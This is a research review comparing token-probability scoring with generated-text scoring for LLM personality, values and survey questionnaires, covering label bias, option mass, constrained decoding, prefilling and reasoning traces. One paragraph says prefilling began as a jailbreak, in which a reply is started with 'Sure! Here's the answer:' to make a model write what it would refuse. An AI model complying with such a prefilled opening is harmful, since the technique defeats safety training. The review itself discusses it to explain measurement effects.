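Serapio-García and colleagues used option probabilities in personality tests on a large scale, testing 18 models mainly with a 300-item questionnaire. They distinguish a generative mode, in which the model writes text, from a scoring mode, in which it assigns a probability to a continuation the researcher supplies. For the PaLM models, whose probabilities they could read directly, they took the option with the highest log-probability as the answer.

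Access to probabilities varied widely among the other models, so the researchers used constrained decoding to make each of these models produce its most likely option from the permitted list. If each option is a single token, this picks the same answer as comparing the options' probabilities directly, because blocking all other tokens doesn't change which option is most likely.

Serapio-García and colleagues give two reasons for presenting each item in its own prompt and scoring the answer by token probabilities. Other items can't influence the answer, and the scoring is deterministic. Reliability statistics depend on how answers vary from item to item, and random sampling would add variation unrelated to the trait. They introduced variation through the prompts instead, combining 50 short biographies with five introductory phrases and five wordings of the scale to make 1,250 versions of each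 item.

Neither reason requires probabilities, because a researcher who scores text can also ask each item separately and use greedy decoding, which is deterministic. Serapio-García and colleagues also kept only the top option, so they discarded the distribution that makes probabilities attractive.

The best evidence that the option-probability scores reflect something users would notice comes from a second experiment. When researchers prompted models to show different levels of a trait, the prompted personality also showed in the social media posts the models wrote. This connects option probabilities with generated text. But because the prompts told the models which personality to adopt, it is weaker evidence about the traits a model shows without such instructions.

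### The probability of an option and the probability of a reply

Researchers use the word "log-probability" for two measures that answer different questions. The probability of an option token indicates how likely a model is to answer "4" when a prompt asks it to rate itself. The probability of a whole candidate reply indicates how likely the model is to write that exact text in response to, for example, a user's request for advice. To calculate it, the researcher supplies the reply and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

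log P(r | s) = Σ log P(wᵢ | s, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here s is the prompt, r is the reply and wᵢ is the i-th token of r. Each token's probability depends on the prompt and all earlier tokens of the reply.

Scoring a whole reply is closer to the direct measurement that Hu and Levy recommend, since the model doesn't have to describe itself. It also involves no option tokens, so option mass and label bias don't arise. The main difficulty is that longer replies tend to have lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 20-token reply has a probability of about one in a million and a 40-token reply about one in a trillion, so the shorter reply scores higher regardless of its content. Dividing the summed log probabilities by the number of tokens corrects for this but can change the ranking. Kauf and colleagues add that common words raise the score.

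Adding up scores over many tokens can also hide a difference at one key word. In a second experiment, Kauf and colleagues used sentences that made sense only in context, such as one about a girl with a little beak. They compared a helpful context, in which the girl had dressed up as a canary, with an unhelpful one. The helpful context made the key word, such as "beak", more probable in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, but it made the whole sentence more probable in only 76% to 84%. The models seem to adjust their predictions quickly after an unexpected word, so the later tokens partly cancel the effect.

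*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) notes that some closed services return probabilities for the tokens a model generates but not for text that the researcher supplies. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the study therefore instead used the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the first position, which it warns is not equivalent to scoring the target text.

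### Self-ratings compared with replies to users

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used whole-reply probabilities to check whether questionnaires predict how models respond to users. The study tested eight open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families: Gemma 3, GPT-OSS, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.

Each model first rated itself on standard questionnaires. The 40-item and 21-item versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measure ten basic values, such as benevolence and power. The 44-item and 10-item versions of the Big Five Inventory (BFI) measure five personality traits. Song and colleagues presented every scale in both directions and averaged the ratings.

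For the comparison, Song and colleagues used Value Portrait, which contains 104 real queries from chatbot logs and advice forums, each with five plausible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how similar these replies were to their own thinking. A reply was tagged with a value or trait if its ratings correlated with that value or trait at .30 or more. Song and colleagues calculated the log-probability each model gave to each reply. For every value and trait, they averaged the tagged replies within each query and then across queries. They then ranked the ten values and the five traits separately for each model and compared these rankings with the ones from the questionnaires.

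| Rankings compared | Mean rank correlation | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | .74 | .42 | .94 |
| Reply probabilities and PVQ-40 | .31 | −.08 | .72 |
| Reply probabilities and PVQ-21 | .28 | −.11 | .64 |
| BFI-44 and BFI-10 | .77 | .21 | 1.00 |
| Reply probabilities and BFI-44 | .26 | −.50 | .90 |
| Reply probabilities and BFI-10 | .11 | −.80 | .90 |

The two versions of a questionnaire agreed with each other much better than either agreed with the reply probabilities. The gap was statistically significant for both values (p = .004) and traits (p = .016), and it remained when Song and colleagues divided each log-probability by the reply's length.

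Results for single models are rougher, particularly for personality. With only five traits, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise identical ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to .9. For Qwen 3 235B, the reply probabilities correlated at .90 with the long version of the BFI questionnaire and .05 with the short one, but the two versions correlated at only .21 with each other.

Song and colleagues then examined why the questionnaire scores were consistent. The value or trait an item measured explained 53% of the variation in item scores on the PVQ-40 and 49% on the BFI-44, compared with 23% and 9% expected by chance. It explained no more of the variation in reply probabilities than expected by chance. One possible reason is that questionnaire items make their purpose obvious. When given a questionnaire item and the definition of a trait or value, the models could usually tell whether the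 item measured it. Their scores on this task, where 1 is perfect, averaged between .69 and .83 for the four questionnaires and .09 for the replies to users.

To test this explanation, the researchers rewrote the items. For example, they replaced "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The share of variation explained fell from 49% to 24% on the BFI-44. On the PVQ-40 it fell from 53% to 43%, a less certain drop (p = .078). Agreement with the reply probabilities rose on both questionnaires. At least some of the consistency of the original questionnaires therefore seems to come from their wording.

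The two measures also gave different results when the models played a role. Song and colleagues assigned demographic identities, such as young or left-wing, to seven of the models and compared the resulting changes in values with group differences in the European Social Survey. Their similarity score, which is 1 when two patterns of change point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged .60 for the PVQ-40 and .47 for the PVQ-21, but −.03 for the reply probabilities.

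In people, the Value Portrait replies are linked to what the questionnaires measure. Participants whose data had not been used to estimate the links gave higher similarity ratings to replies that matched their own questionnaire profile. But these ratings concern a reply's meaning, whereas its log-probability also depends on its exact wording. Each value's score comes from a different set of replies, so a value can rank low because its replies are unusually phrased. Correcting for length removes only part of this problem. This noise could account for some of the missing structure in the reply probabilities. Song and colleagues place their measure between a questionnaire and free generation because it covers only replies chosen in advance.

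The study compares self-ratings with replies to users, so the question changes along with the scoring method, and the reply probabilities involve no option tokens. It therefore does not show that first-token scoring is better. Isolating the effect of the scoring method would require scoring the same items both ways. Contreras did this under a strict answer format and got nearly identical results. A researcher who reads "4" from the probabilities instead of the text is still using the same item with the same obvious wording, so the resulting profile would probably match the replies to users just as poorly.

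### When little probability falls on the options

Critics of first-token scoring object that a rescaled score becomes unreliable when the option mass is small, which is likely in models with high mismatch rates like those Wang and colleagues reported. Rescaling divides by the option mass, so when that mass is small, a tiny change in the model's distribution can look like a large change in personality. Suppose that 0.002 of probability moves from "2" to "5". The expected score rises by less than 0.01 points if the option mass is 0.9, but by 0.6 points if it is 0.01.

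The main advantage of probabilities, their sensitivity to small changes, therefore helps only when the options hold most of the probability. Besides making the answer come first, researchers can report the options' total probability next to every score and decide in advance how low it may fall before they discard the item. Taking the ratio of two option probabilities, as in the "yes" and "no" comparison, avoids dividing by this total, but the ratio still describes only the replies that open with an option, which are rare when the total is low.

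### Labels that attract probability

A model can give an option label extra probability regardless of the answer it stands for. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, measured this in 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs to collect facts such as people's sex, income and health insurance. Each prompt listed lettered options and ended with "Answer:", and the researchers rescaled the probabilities of the letters at the next position.

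They also presented the answers in different orders, so that each one appeared under each letter. A model that responded only to the content would then choose every letter equally often. For a question with k options, they defined the bias towards "A" as

P(A) − 1/k

where P(A) is the probability of "A" averaged over the orders. All the models had a substantial bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Instruction tuning made little difference. The preference for "A" persisted even when that label was not the first on the list.

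The standard remedy is to average each answer's probability over all the orders. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this, the base models' answers became almost uniform on every question. People's answers are far from uniform on some of these questions. For example, most people say they have not given birth in the past year. The instruction-tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were still closer to uniform than to the census. Even GPT-4, which came closest to the human data, was nearer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

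Averaging removed the label bias, and in the base models almost nothing remained. The same can happen with a personality item. If a model ignores the statement and always favours the same labels, averaging its scores over the two directions of a five-point scale gives exactly 3, whatever the bias. A neutral answer also gives 3. Telling these cases apart requires reporting the two directions separately, because a neutral model scores about 3 both times, while a biased one might score 1.5 and 4.5.

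It is unclear how far the census result applies to trait items. A language model has no sex or income to report, so a uniform answer is not clearly an error, whereas a chat model may have stable habits that a trait item can measure. But Lin's depression ratings shifted considerably when the letters were reversed, which shows that label bias also affects more recent work. Scoring the generated text does not automatically avoid this bias, because if a reply begins with its answer letter, that letter comes from the same biased distribution.

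### Which providers return probabilities

Many companies don't let researchers see the probabilities. Hu and Levy had to leave ChatGPT and GPT-4 out of their 2023 study for this reason. Two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI also stopped providing log-probabilities for arbitrary tokens from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, one of its remaining models that offered them.

Most model APIs still don't return log-probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested OpenRouter, a service that connects users to models from many providers. Of the 710 endpoints (each a model as offered by one provider) that answered a test query, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Contreras got them from a similar share, 7 of 25 models (28%).

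First-token scoring needs log-probabilities, which some newer models no longer expose. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (September 2026) reports that Google's Gemini models returned them at version 2.5 Pro but stopped from 3.0 Pro, and that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them. A researcher following one family of models over several releases may therefore lose the score partway through. Access can also depend on the interface. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) used Google's Vertex AI platform because it could not get log-probabilities from Gemini's own interface.

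Providers that do return probabilities differ in how many tokens they list. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports a limit of 20 tokens for OpenAI and DeepSeek. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found that the limits on OpenRouter were 5 for Azure and Fireworks AI, 8 for xAI and 20 for the other providers. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, the maximum has fallen in recent closed models.

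A short list matters most when the option mass is small. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who could see only the top five tokens for OpenAI's models, gave a missing option the lower of the leftover probability and the smallest listed probability. Suppose the options are "1" to "5", only "5" is on the list, with a probability of 0.002, and the smallest listed probability is 0.001. Giving each of the other four options 0.001 produces an expected score of 3.33. But their true probabilities could be anywhere from 0 to 0.001, so the true score could be anywhere from 3.2 to 5.

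If a service returns only text, researchers can estimate token probabilities by sampling. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), a study of how to tell whether one model derives from another, sampled up to 16 continuations of each text and counted how often the expected token came next. Rough estimates were adequate because the test needed only to rank the probabilities correctly. Calculating an expected score requires their actual values, and estimating these from samples brings back the sampling error that first-token scoring was meant to avoid. The alternative is to study open models, which researchers can run themselves and which let them read every token probability directly.

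## Does the mismatch disappear when the answer format is controlled?

Critics of first-token scoring take the mismatch between probabilities and written replies as evidence that the probabilities are a poor guide to a model's answers. Its defenders can respond that the researcher read the probabilities before the model was about to answer. If the defenders are right, scores from the same model's probabilities should improve once the answer reliably comes next, but not if the probabilities themselves are the problem.

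Researchers have several ways to get a model to give its answer immediately. Some only make this more likely, while others force it. Forcing an immediate answer can make the two scores agree, but that agreement is weak evidence about the model.

### What each control does to the token sequence

A format control changes the tokens before the position where the researcher reads the score, the tokens the model may produce there, or both.

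| Control | What comes just before the scored position | What the model can produce there |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template alone | The marker that opens the model's turn | Any token |
| Instruction to answer with one letter | The same marker, with the instruction further back in the user's message | Any token, though option labels become more likely |
| Prefilling | The marker, then words the researcher wrote, such as "My answer is" | Any token |
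| JSON answer field | The marker, then a brace, the key "answer" and a colon | Any token, unless the software enforces the format |
| Constrained decoding | Whatever the other controls put there | Only permitted tokens |

The chat template affects whether a cue at the end of a prompt gets the model to answer immediately. If a prompt ends with "Answer:", a model that continues text will usually put an answer after the colon. In a chat prompt, the template closes the user's message after "Answer:" and opens the model's turn, so the next token starts a reply instead of completing the line. In the prompts Ahnert and colleagues used for the 2016 US election, the user's message breaks off at "In the 2016 presidential election, I voted for", and the model can finish that sentence or start one of its own.

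A model instructed to give only a letter may still begin with other words, which is why the strictest wording Wang and colleagues tried reduced the mismatch without removing it. Prefilling puts a cue such as "My answer is" inside the model's own turn, and the model continues as if it had written those words itself. The software must leave that turn open, because if it adds an end-of-message marker after the prefix, the model starts a new reply.

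When the model answers in a JSON field, the score has to be taken at the position of the value. At the first position of the reply, nearly all the probability would be on the opening brace, so the total probability of the answer options would be close to zero even for a model that answers perfectly.

### Which token stands for an option

A researcher who reads probabilities at the right position can still look up the wrong token. Many models have separate tokens for "4" and for "4" with a space in front of it, each with its own probability. After a prefix that ends in a colon, the version with the space is often the natural continuation. If a model gives that version 0.90 and the bare digit 0.01, a researcher who looks up only the bare digit will conclude that the model rarely answers. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti,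 Poppi and colleagues, 2025) accepts a label with up to two spaces or line breaks before it to avoid such errors.

Label style matters too. Letters can double as words, as noted earlier, and digits can overlap with each other. On a scale from 0 to 10, a model that splits "10" into two tokens will put some of the probability meant for 10 on "1". *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) describes survey software that offers Roman numerals as one label style, and these can cause the same problem because "i" may be the beginning of "iii".

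Written-out labels are a greater problem for personality items. "Strongly agree" and "Strongly disagree" begin with the same word, so the first token can't separate the two ends of the scale. Ahnert and colleagues point out that first-token scoring assumes each option has a token that uniquely identifies it. The digits 1 to 5 usually meet this requirement.

### How constrained decoding hides a small option mass

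Constrained decoding sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest. If the permitted tokens are the options, and option k had probability p(k) before the blocking, the model now chooses it with probability

p(k) / m

where m is the option mass. First-token scoring uses the same rescaled distribution. At temperature 1, the average of many constrained replies therefore approaches the expected score, however small m was.

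In the invented example from the beginning, the option mass was 0.12 and the first-token score was 2.67, while freely written replies averaged about 1.7 in the long run. Constrained decoding would make every reply a valid digit, and the long-run average would be 2.67. The mismatch would disappear, but only because the software blocked the sentences in which the model usually answered. All replies would be valid whether the option mass was 0.12 or 0.9999.

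Agreement between the two scores under constrained decoding is therefore not evidence that the first-token score was right. To judge that score, a researcher needs the option mass, which is the total probability on the answer options, from before the other tokens were blocked. Researchers should check whether their software returns probabilities from before or after blocking, because the option mass is always 1 afterwards.

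When labels have several tokens, the constraint can change which option is chosen. Suppose the options are "Strongly agree", "Strongly disagree" and "Neutral". The model gives "Strongly" a probability of 0.02 and "Neutral" 0.01. After "Strongly", it gives "agree" and "disagree" 0.1 each and puts the remaining 0.8 on words that don't complete an option. The full probability is therefore 0.002 for each "Strongly" answer and 0.01 for "Neutral", which is five times as likely as either. But the software applies the constraint one token at a time. Greedy decoding picks "Strongly" as the more probable first token and must then finish with "agree" or "disagree". Sampling would return each of the three options a third of the time.

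### Prefilling on exam questions

Cappelletti and colleagues tested the position explanation on eight open chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 14 multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reading, common sense and reasoning. In the standard condition, they took the most probable option label at the first position of the reply. In the other condition, they began the reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and took the most probable label at the next position.

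They also checked how often the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was an option label. The table gives this share for MMLU (a 57-subject knowledge test) and the average gain in accuracy over all 14 tests.

| Model | Top token is a label, no prefix | Top token is a label, with prefix | Average gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 99.2% | 25.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 0% | 56.4% | 14.9 |
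| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 65.8% | 89.9% | 3.4 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 3.0 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 2.4 |
| Ministral 8B | 37.1% | 55.3% | 1.8 |

Gemma 2 9B provides the clearest support for the position explanation. It always began its replies with "The", as in "The correct answer is", so its most probable first token was never an answer label. When Cappelletti and colleagues compared only the labels at that position, the most probable one was correct for 33.9% of MMLU questions. When they compared the labels after this opening phrase instead, accuracy rose to 72.1%. On SciQ, a science test, it rose from 31.8% to 98.3%.

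Accuracy doesn't always suffer this much when the top token is rarely a valid label. Llama 3.1 8B rarely had a label as its top token, yet its most probable label was correct for 63.1% of MMLU questions, and the prefix raised this only to 68.4%. For Phi-4, the top token was a label less than half the time even after the prefix, but the most probable label was correct for 79.7% of questions. When other tokens are more probable than the labels, the label probabilities may still rank the answers well, or they may be close to useless. Researchers can use an answer key to check which is true for MMLU, but they can't do this for personality items, which have no correct answers.

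Instructions were less reliable than prefilling. Cappelletti and colleagues also tried adding "Please answer only with", followed by the list of options, to the user's message. This raised Gemma 2 9B's average accuracy across the 14 tests by about 23 points, nearly as much as the prefix did. But it raised Llama 3.1 8B's average by less than one point and lowered Mistral Nemo's by about four.

Prefilling also made the labels more likely to be answers. Cappelletti and colleagues counted the different tokens that followed a valid label and divided that count by the percentage of valid labels. A high ratio suggests that the label often began a sentence instead of giving an answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, prefilling lowered the ratio from 4.38 to 0.05.

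When Cappelletti and colleagues fixed the answer's position with a prefill, first-token scores were usually at least as accurate as text scores. To get the text scores, they let the models answer freely and had other language models match the replies to the answer options. When Llama 3.1 70B did the matching, text scoring was noticeably better only on a mathematics test and a set of harder science questions, where working through the problem first helps.

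The prefix can also change the answer. Average accuracy across ten prefix wordings was mostly close to accuracy with the default wording. But on Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions, Gemma 7B scored 77.5% without a prefix, 64.3% with the default prefix and 70.4% on average across the ten. If a similar change happened on a values questionnaire, it would look as if the model held a different value. Anyone who prefills answers to a questionnaire should therefore try several wordings.

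Prefilling can also suppress refusals. It began as an attack on safety training, in which an attacker starts the model's reply with "Sure! Here's the answer:" so that the model goes on to write something it would otherwise have refused to write. Suppressing refusals doesn't matter much in an exam, but on a questionnaire, prefilling "My answer is" prevents replies such as "As an AI, I don't have habits in the human sense". The score then describes how the model answers once it is committed to answering, and the researcher has to measure separately how often it would have answered without the prefill.

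### Eight methods on simulated survey answers

Ahnert and colleagues compared more kinds of control than the other researchers covered here, using 32 million simulated survey responses. They gave ten open-weight models descriptions of real survey participants and asked them to predict each person's answer. The models came from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families and had 1 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the ten were Qwen models with reasoning switched on. The models predicted votes in the 2016 US election and the 2017 and 2025 German elections, and opinions on seven social questions from the American Trends Panel, a US survey.

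Three of their methods use token probabilities. The first takes them at the start of the reply. The second does the same but restricts the vocabulary to the options. The third also restricts the vocabulary, but takes the probabilities after the prefix "My answer is". In three more methods, the model fills in a JSON object under constrained decoding. The object contains a single option, some reasoning followed by an option, or a probability for every option. In the last two methods, the model answers freely and then classifies its own reply, either as one option or as a set of probabilities.

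To test consistency, Ahnert and colleagues presented the options in four formats: written out or labelled with letters, each in the original and the reversed order. They measured how well each method agreed with itself across the formats using Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0.74 therefore does not mean that two methods agreed 74% of the time.

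The table gives kappa for the models with 32 to 70 billion parameters. The last two columns cover all models and show how much better or worse each method predicted the human data than plain first-token probabilities did. Individual alignment is how well a method predicted each participant's own answer, and group alignment is how well it predicted the distribution of answers in groups such as women or residents of a state. The coefficients are in standard deviations, and higher is better.

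| Method | Kappa across option formats | Individual alignment | Group alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.27 | 0 (reference) | 0 (reference) |
| First-token, restricted vocabulary | 0.53 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| Answer prefix | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| JSON, one option ("restricted choice") | 0.74 | 1.54 | 0.85 |
| JSON, reasoning then option | 0.69 | 1.58 | 1.09 |
| JSON, probability for each option | 0.60 | 1.44 | 1.43 |
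| Open text, classified as one option | 0.76 | 1.44 | 0.88 |
| Open text, classified as probabilities | 0.69 | 1.27 | 1.10 |

Two of these coefficients, those for the group alignment of the restricted first-token method and the individual alignment of the answer prefix, do not differ significantly from zero. Ahnert and colleagues advise against the three methods based on token probabilities and recommend trying the JSON methods first. Open text gave similar results but needed far more computing time.

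Restricted choice, like first-token scoring, selects its answer from token probabilities. Under greedy decoding with single-letter labels, it returns the most probable label at the position of the JSON value. Much of the gap between 0.27 and 0.74 must therefore come from what surrounds the answer, including the JSON instruction and the fixed characters before the value, rather than from a difference between probabilities and generated text. With written-out options, restricted choice also has the advantage of producing the entire option, while first-token scoring uses only its beginning. Ahnert and colleagues suggest that the JSON tasks are closer to those used in instruction tuning.

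The weak result for the answer prefix is harder to reconcile with the exam results. The two teams used different wordings, and Cappelletti and colleagues labelled all their options with symbols, while half of the formats Ahnert and colleagues used had written-out options. The tasks also differ. The exam questions have correct answers that the model may know, whereas in the other task it has to guess how a stranger voted. None of the experiments separates these explanations, so a prefix that works in one setting needs testing again in another.

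Ahnert and colleagues also calculated the kappa values only from runs in which at least 90% of the responses contained a valid option. The token-probability methods produced invalid responses more often, and the 0.27 for plain first-token probabilities describes only the runs in which that method usually returned a valid option.

Results for the American Trends Panel are the most relevant to personality research, because its questions had five ordered options. On the three election surveys, restricted choice improved individual alignment over first-token probabilities by 0.15 to 0.24, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. On the panel questions, the improvement was 0.015 and not statistically significant, and group alignment was slightly worse. Classified open text improved individual alignment slightly more, by 0.037. So most of the study's evidence against first-token probabilities comes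 from predicting votes, with up to ten options, and much less comes from rating scales.

All of the study's results come from models acting as political scientists and predicting other people's answers. The human data can be used to check those predictions, but not to determine which method best captures a model's answers about itself. Ahnert and colleagues also observe that perfect consistency isn't always desirable in this task, because a short description of a person leaves real doubt about their vote.

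Controlling the format also doesn't stop a model from favouring options because of their position in the list. Kreutner and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Ahnert's, describe earlier experiments in which Llama 3.1 8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first. With the options reversed, they counted 50% of Llama 3.3 70B's responses as fully robust, but only 8% of Llama 3.1 8B's.

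### Reading the score inside a JSON answer field

A JSON field gives the researcher a fixed place to read the probability, and including tokens from outside that field can lose much of the information. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) tested whether token probabilities predict which answers are correct when Gemma 2 2B answers mostly reading questions in a structured format. Their measure is 1 if the score separates correct from incorrect answers perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. The average log-probability of the tokens in the answer field scored 0.80, while the average over the whole output, including the format's punctuation and a longer explanation, scored 0.64. The test covered only one small model, on questions with known answers.

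Contreras provides the closest test on questions about the model itself. The two scores correlated at .999 on average for seven models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek V3.2, DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Contreras asked for a JSON object in the prompt and also turned on the provider's JSON mode where there was one.

The scoring formula uses the log-probability of each option token but doesn't specify where in the reply it is measured, which was almost certainly at the integer. If so, the two scores were largely bound to agree, because the model samples its integer from the same distribution that the probability score averages. Contreras appropriately concludes only that 30 replies are enough to recover the expected score.

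The models' repeated answers to the same item may also have varied too little for the test to be demanding. Suppose Contreras calculated the correlation across items, and a model's average answers had a standard deviation of one scale point. A correlation of .999 with 30 replies per item would then mean that repeated answers to an item typically differed from their average by only about a quarter of a point.

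Two of the seven models, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek R1, wrote a reasoning trace before the JSON object, so Contreras gave them a limit of 4,096 tokens instead of 512 to leave room for the answer. For these two models, the probability score could change with each new trace, although Contreras calls it deterministic, with one value per item.

Contreras originally planned to use probabilities as the main score wherever a model returned them. The final study instead used sampled replies for all 25 models, so that every score came from the same method and the replies could be split into halves to check the results. The change was made for coverage and design reasons, so it isn't evidence against probabilities.

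For a short answer in a fixed format, then, the choice between the two scores hardly matters. Item format mattered far more in the same study. Besides the agreement items, Contreras wrote 60 scenario items on the same 12 kinds of behaviour. Each scenario describes a user's request and offers four possible responses. Yet the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.067.

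Agreement between two scores of the same answer also doesn't show whether the answer is true. Contreras had 151 people rate 300 of the models' replies to realistic user requests, and these ratings were used to calculate the average correlation of .09 mentioned at the start (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18). The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 to .78, depending on the trait, so noise in them can't explain such a low figure. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at .40, though its interval included zero. For guardedness, the tendency to hold back or refuse, the correlation was −.14, even though people's ratings were most reliable on this trait. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the seven models on which the two scoring methods agreed almost perfectly, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but human raters placed it almost two standard deviations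 above the average.

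## What reasoning before the answer does to each score

Prefilling and JSON fields bring the answer forward to a known position, whereas reasoning delays it, sometimes by thousands of tokens, and can change it. The models in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025), a study of mathematical problem-solving, wrote their reasoning between tags and gave the final answer after the closing tag. Other models reason only when the prompt asks them to, for instance with "Let's think step by step".

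When a model reasons before answering, the first token of its reply belongs to the reasoning trace, not the answer. That token may still affect the answer, because different openings lead to different traces. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examined models trained on a mixture of short, direct solutions and longer ones that backtrack. In these models, opening tokens such as "Let" or "To" could lead to reasoning of very different structure, length and accuracy on the same question.

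### Three places to read the score

If a model allows it, a researcher can switch reasoning off and score the direct answer. Reading the option tokens' probabilities at the start of a reasoning trace is no substitute, because their total probability there is close to zero.

Researchers can also take the score from the answer position after a single reasoning trace, as Ahnert and colleagues did. The model may not give one of the options next, even when it has finished the trace. Their token-probability methods returned invalid responses especially often with reasoning models.

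The remaining choice is to average over many traces. If r is a trace and a is an answer option, the probability that the model ends up giving a is

P(a) = Σ P(r) · P(a | r)

where the sum runs over all possible traces, P(r) is the probability that the model writes trace r, and P(a | r) is the probability of the answer once that trace is in place. Nobody can list all the traces, so in practice a researcher samples some and takes the plain average of P(a | r). No weights are needed, since likely traces turn up more often in the sample. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single trace is inadequate for understanding what drives a reasoning model's decision, because the model defines a distribution over many.

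The average of first-token probabilities over sampled reasoning traces depends on the sampling temperature and the order of averaging and rescaling. Traces sampled at a temperature below 1 overrepresent the more probable continuations, and the recommended temperature for a reasoning model can be below 1 (it is 0.6 for the DeepSeek-R1 series). The total probability on the answer options may also differ between traces, for example when some end in a decision not to answer. Rescaling each trace's probabilities to sum to 1 before averaging would then give a near-refusal as much weight as a clear answer. Averaging the raw probabilities first and rescaling afterwards avoids this.

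### An invented example with two kinds of trace

Suppose a model rates itself on a five-point item and gives probability only to options 4 and 2. Its reasoning favours 4 in 60% of traces and 2 in the other 40%. After each trace, the model gives the favoured option a probability of 0.98 and the other option 0.02.

| | Trace favouring 4 | Trace favouring 2 | Average over traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it occurs | 0.60 | 0.40 | |
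| Probability of 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.596 |
| Probability of 2 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.404 |
| Expected score | 3.96 | 2.04 | 3.19 |

The true probability of 4 is 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.596. A researcher who reads the score after only one trace will see 0.98 or 0.02 and conclude that the model is almost certain. Greedy decoding makes this worse because it returns the same trace every time, so the result looks repeatable.

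The variance of the answers is the sum of the variance that remains once a trace is fixed, here 0.08, and the variance between traces, here 0.88. About 92% of the variance therefore can't be measured from a single trace.

Reasoning before the answer removes most of the efficiency that first-token scoring has for direct answers. To estimate the average answer with a standard error of 0.1, a researcher needs 89 traces if they read the probabilities after each one, and 97 if they record only the written answers. Both methods estimate the same P(a) at temperature 1, and generating the traces takes nearly all the compute in either. If a reasoning model returns no log-probabilities, a researcher therefore loses very little efficiency by using sampled text in a case like this one.

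### Why one trace looks so certain

The 0.98 in the example is invented, but there is reason to expect high figures, because traces often end by stating an answer that the model then only has to repeat. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested how far the final answer depends on that closing statement by giving open models maths problems with complete, correct reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with 30% for Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and about 1% for Qwen 2.5 32B.

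A second test varied whether the reasoning stated an answer. When Garcia introduced errors into the last third of the reasoning, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B fell by 76 percentage points. When he first removed the line announcing the answer, similar errors lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so most of the apparent importance of those last steps came from that line.

The finding applies to traces that already contain an explicit answer, so the reasoning before that answer may still matter. When models wrote their own traces, Garcia found that they settled on an answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. In the main tests, though, Garcia supplied the traces, and Macar and colleagues found that artificial edits to a trace had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with resampling the model's own text.

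The largest model resisted a wrong conclusion that its correct working contradicted. On a personality item, no arithmetic can show that "so I would choose 4" is a mistake. Larger models will therefore probably follow their stated conclusions on these items too, although Garcia tested only maths and commonsense questions. If they do, the probability at the answer position mainly measures how reliably the model repeats its conclusion, and is weak evidence of how close it came to concluding something else.

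Resampling can recover some of that information. Macar and colleagues stop a reasoning trace at a chosen point and let the model continue from there many times. Doing this with a questionnaire item would show how much the answer could still vary at that point.

### How much reasoning narrows the ratings

The clearest measurements of narrowing come from models that rate other models' replies. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models score replies from 1 to 9, either immediately or after writing a brief explanation. They computed the standard deviation of each rating from the probabilities of the nine scores. The table gives the average standard deviations, converted to points on the nine-point scale. RewardBench and MT-Bench are collections of replies with known human preferences.

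| Model and collection | Direct rating | Rating after an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 0.74 | 0.54 |

The spread was smaller after reasoning in every reported comparison, including those where the model judged two replies against each other. The proposed explanation is that the model commits to one line of reasoning and discards the uncertainty it started with.

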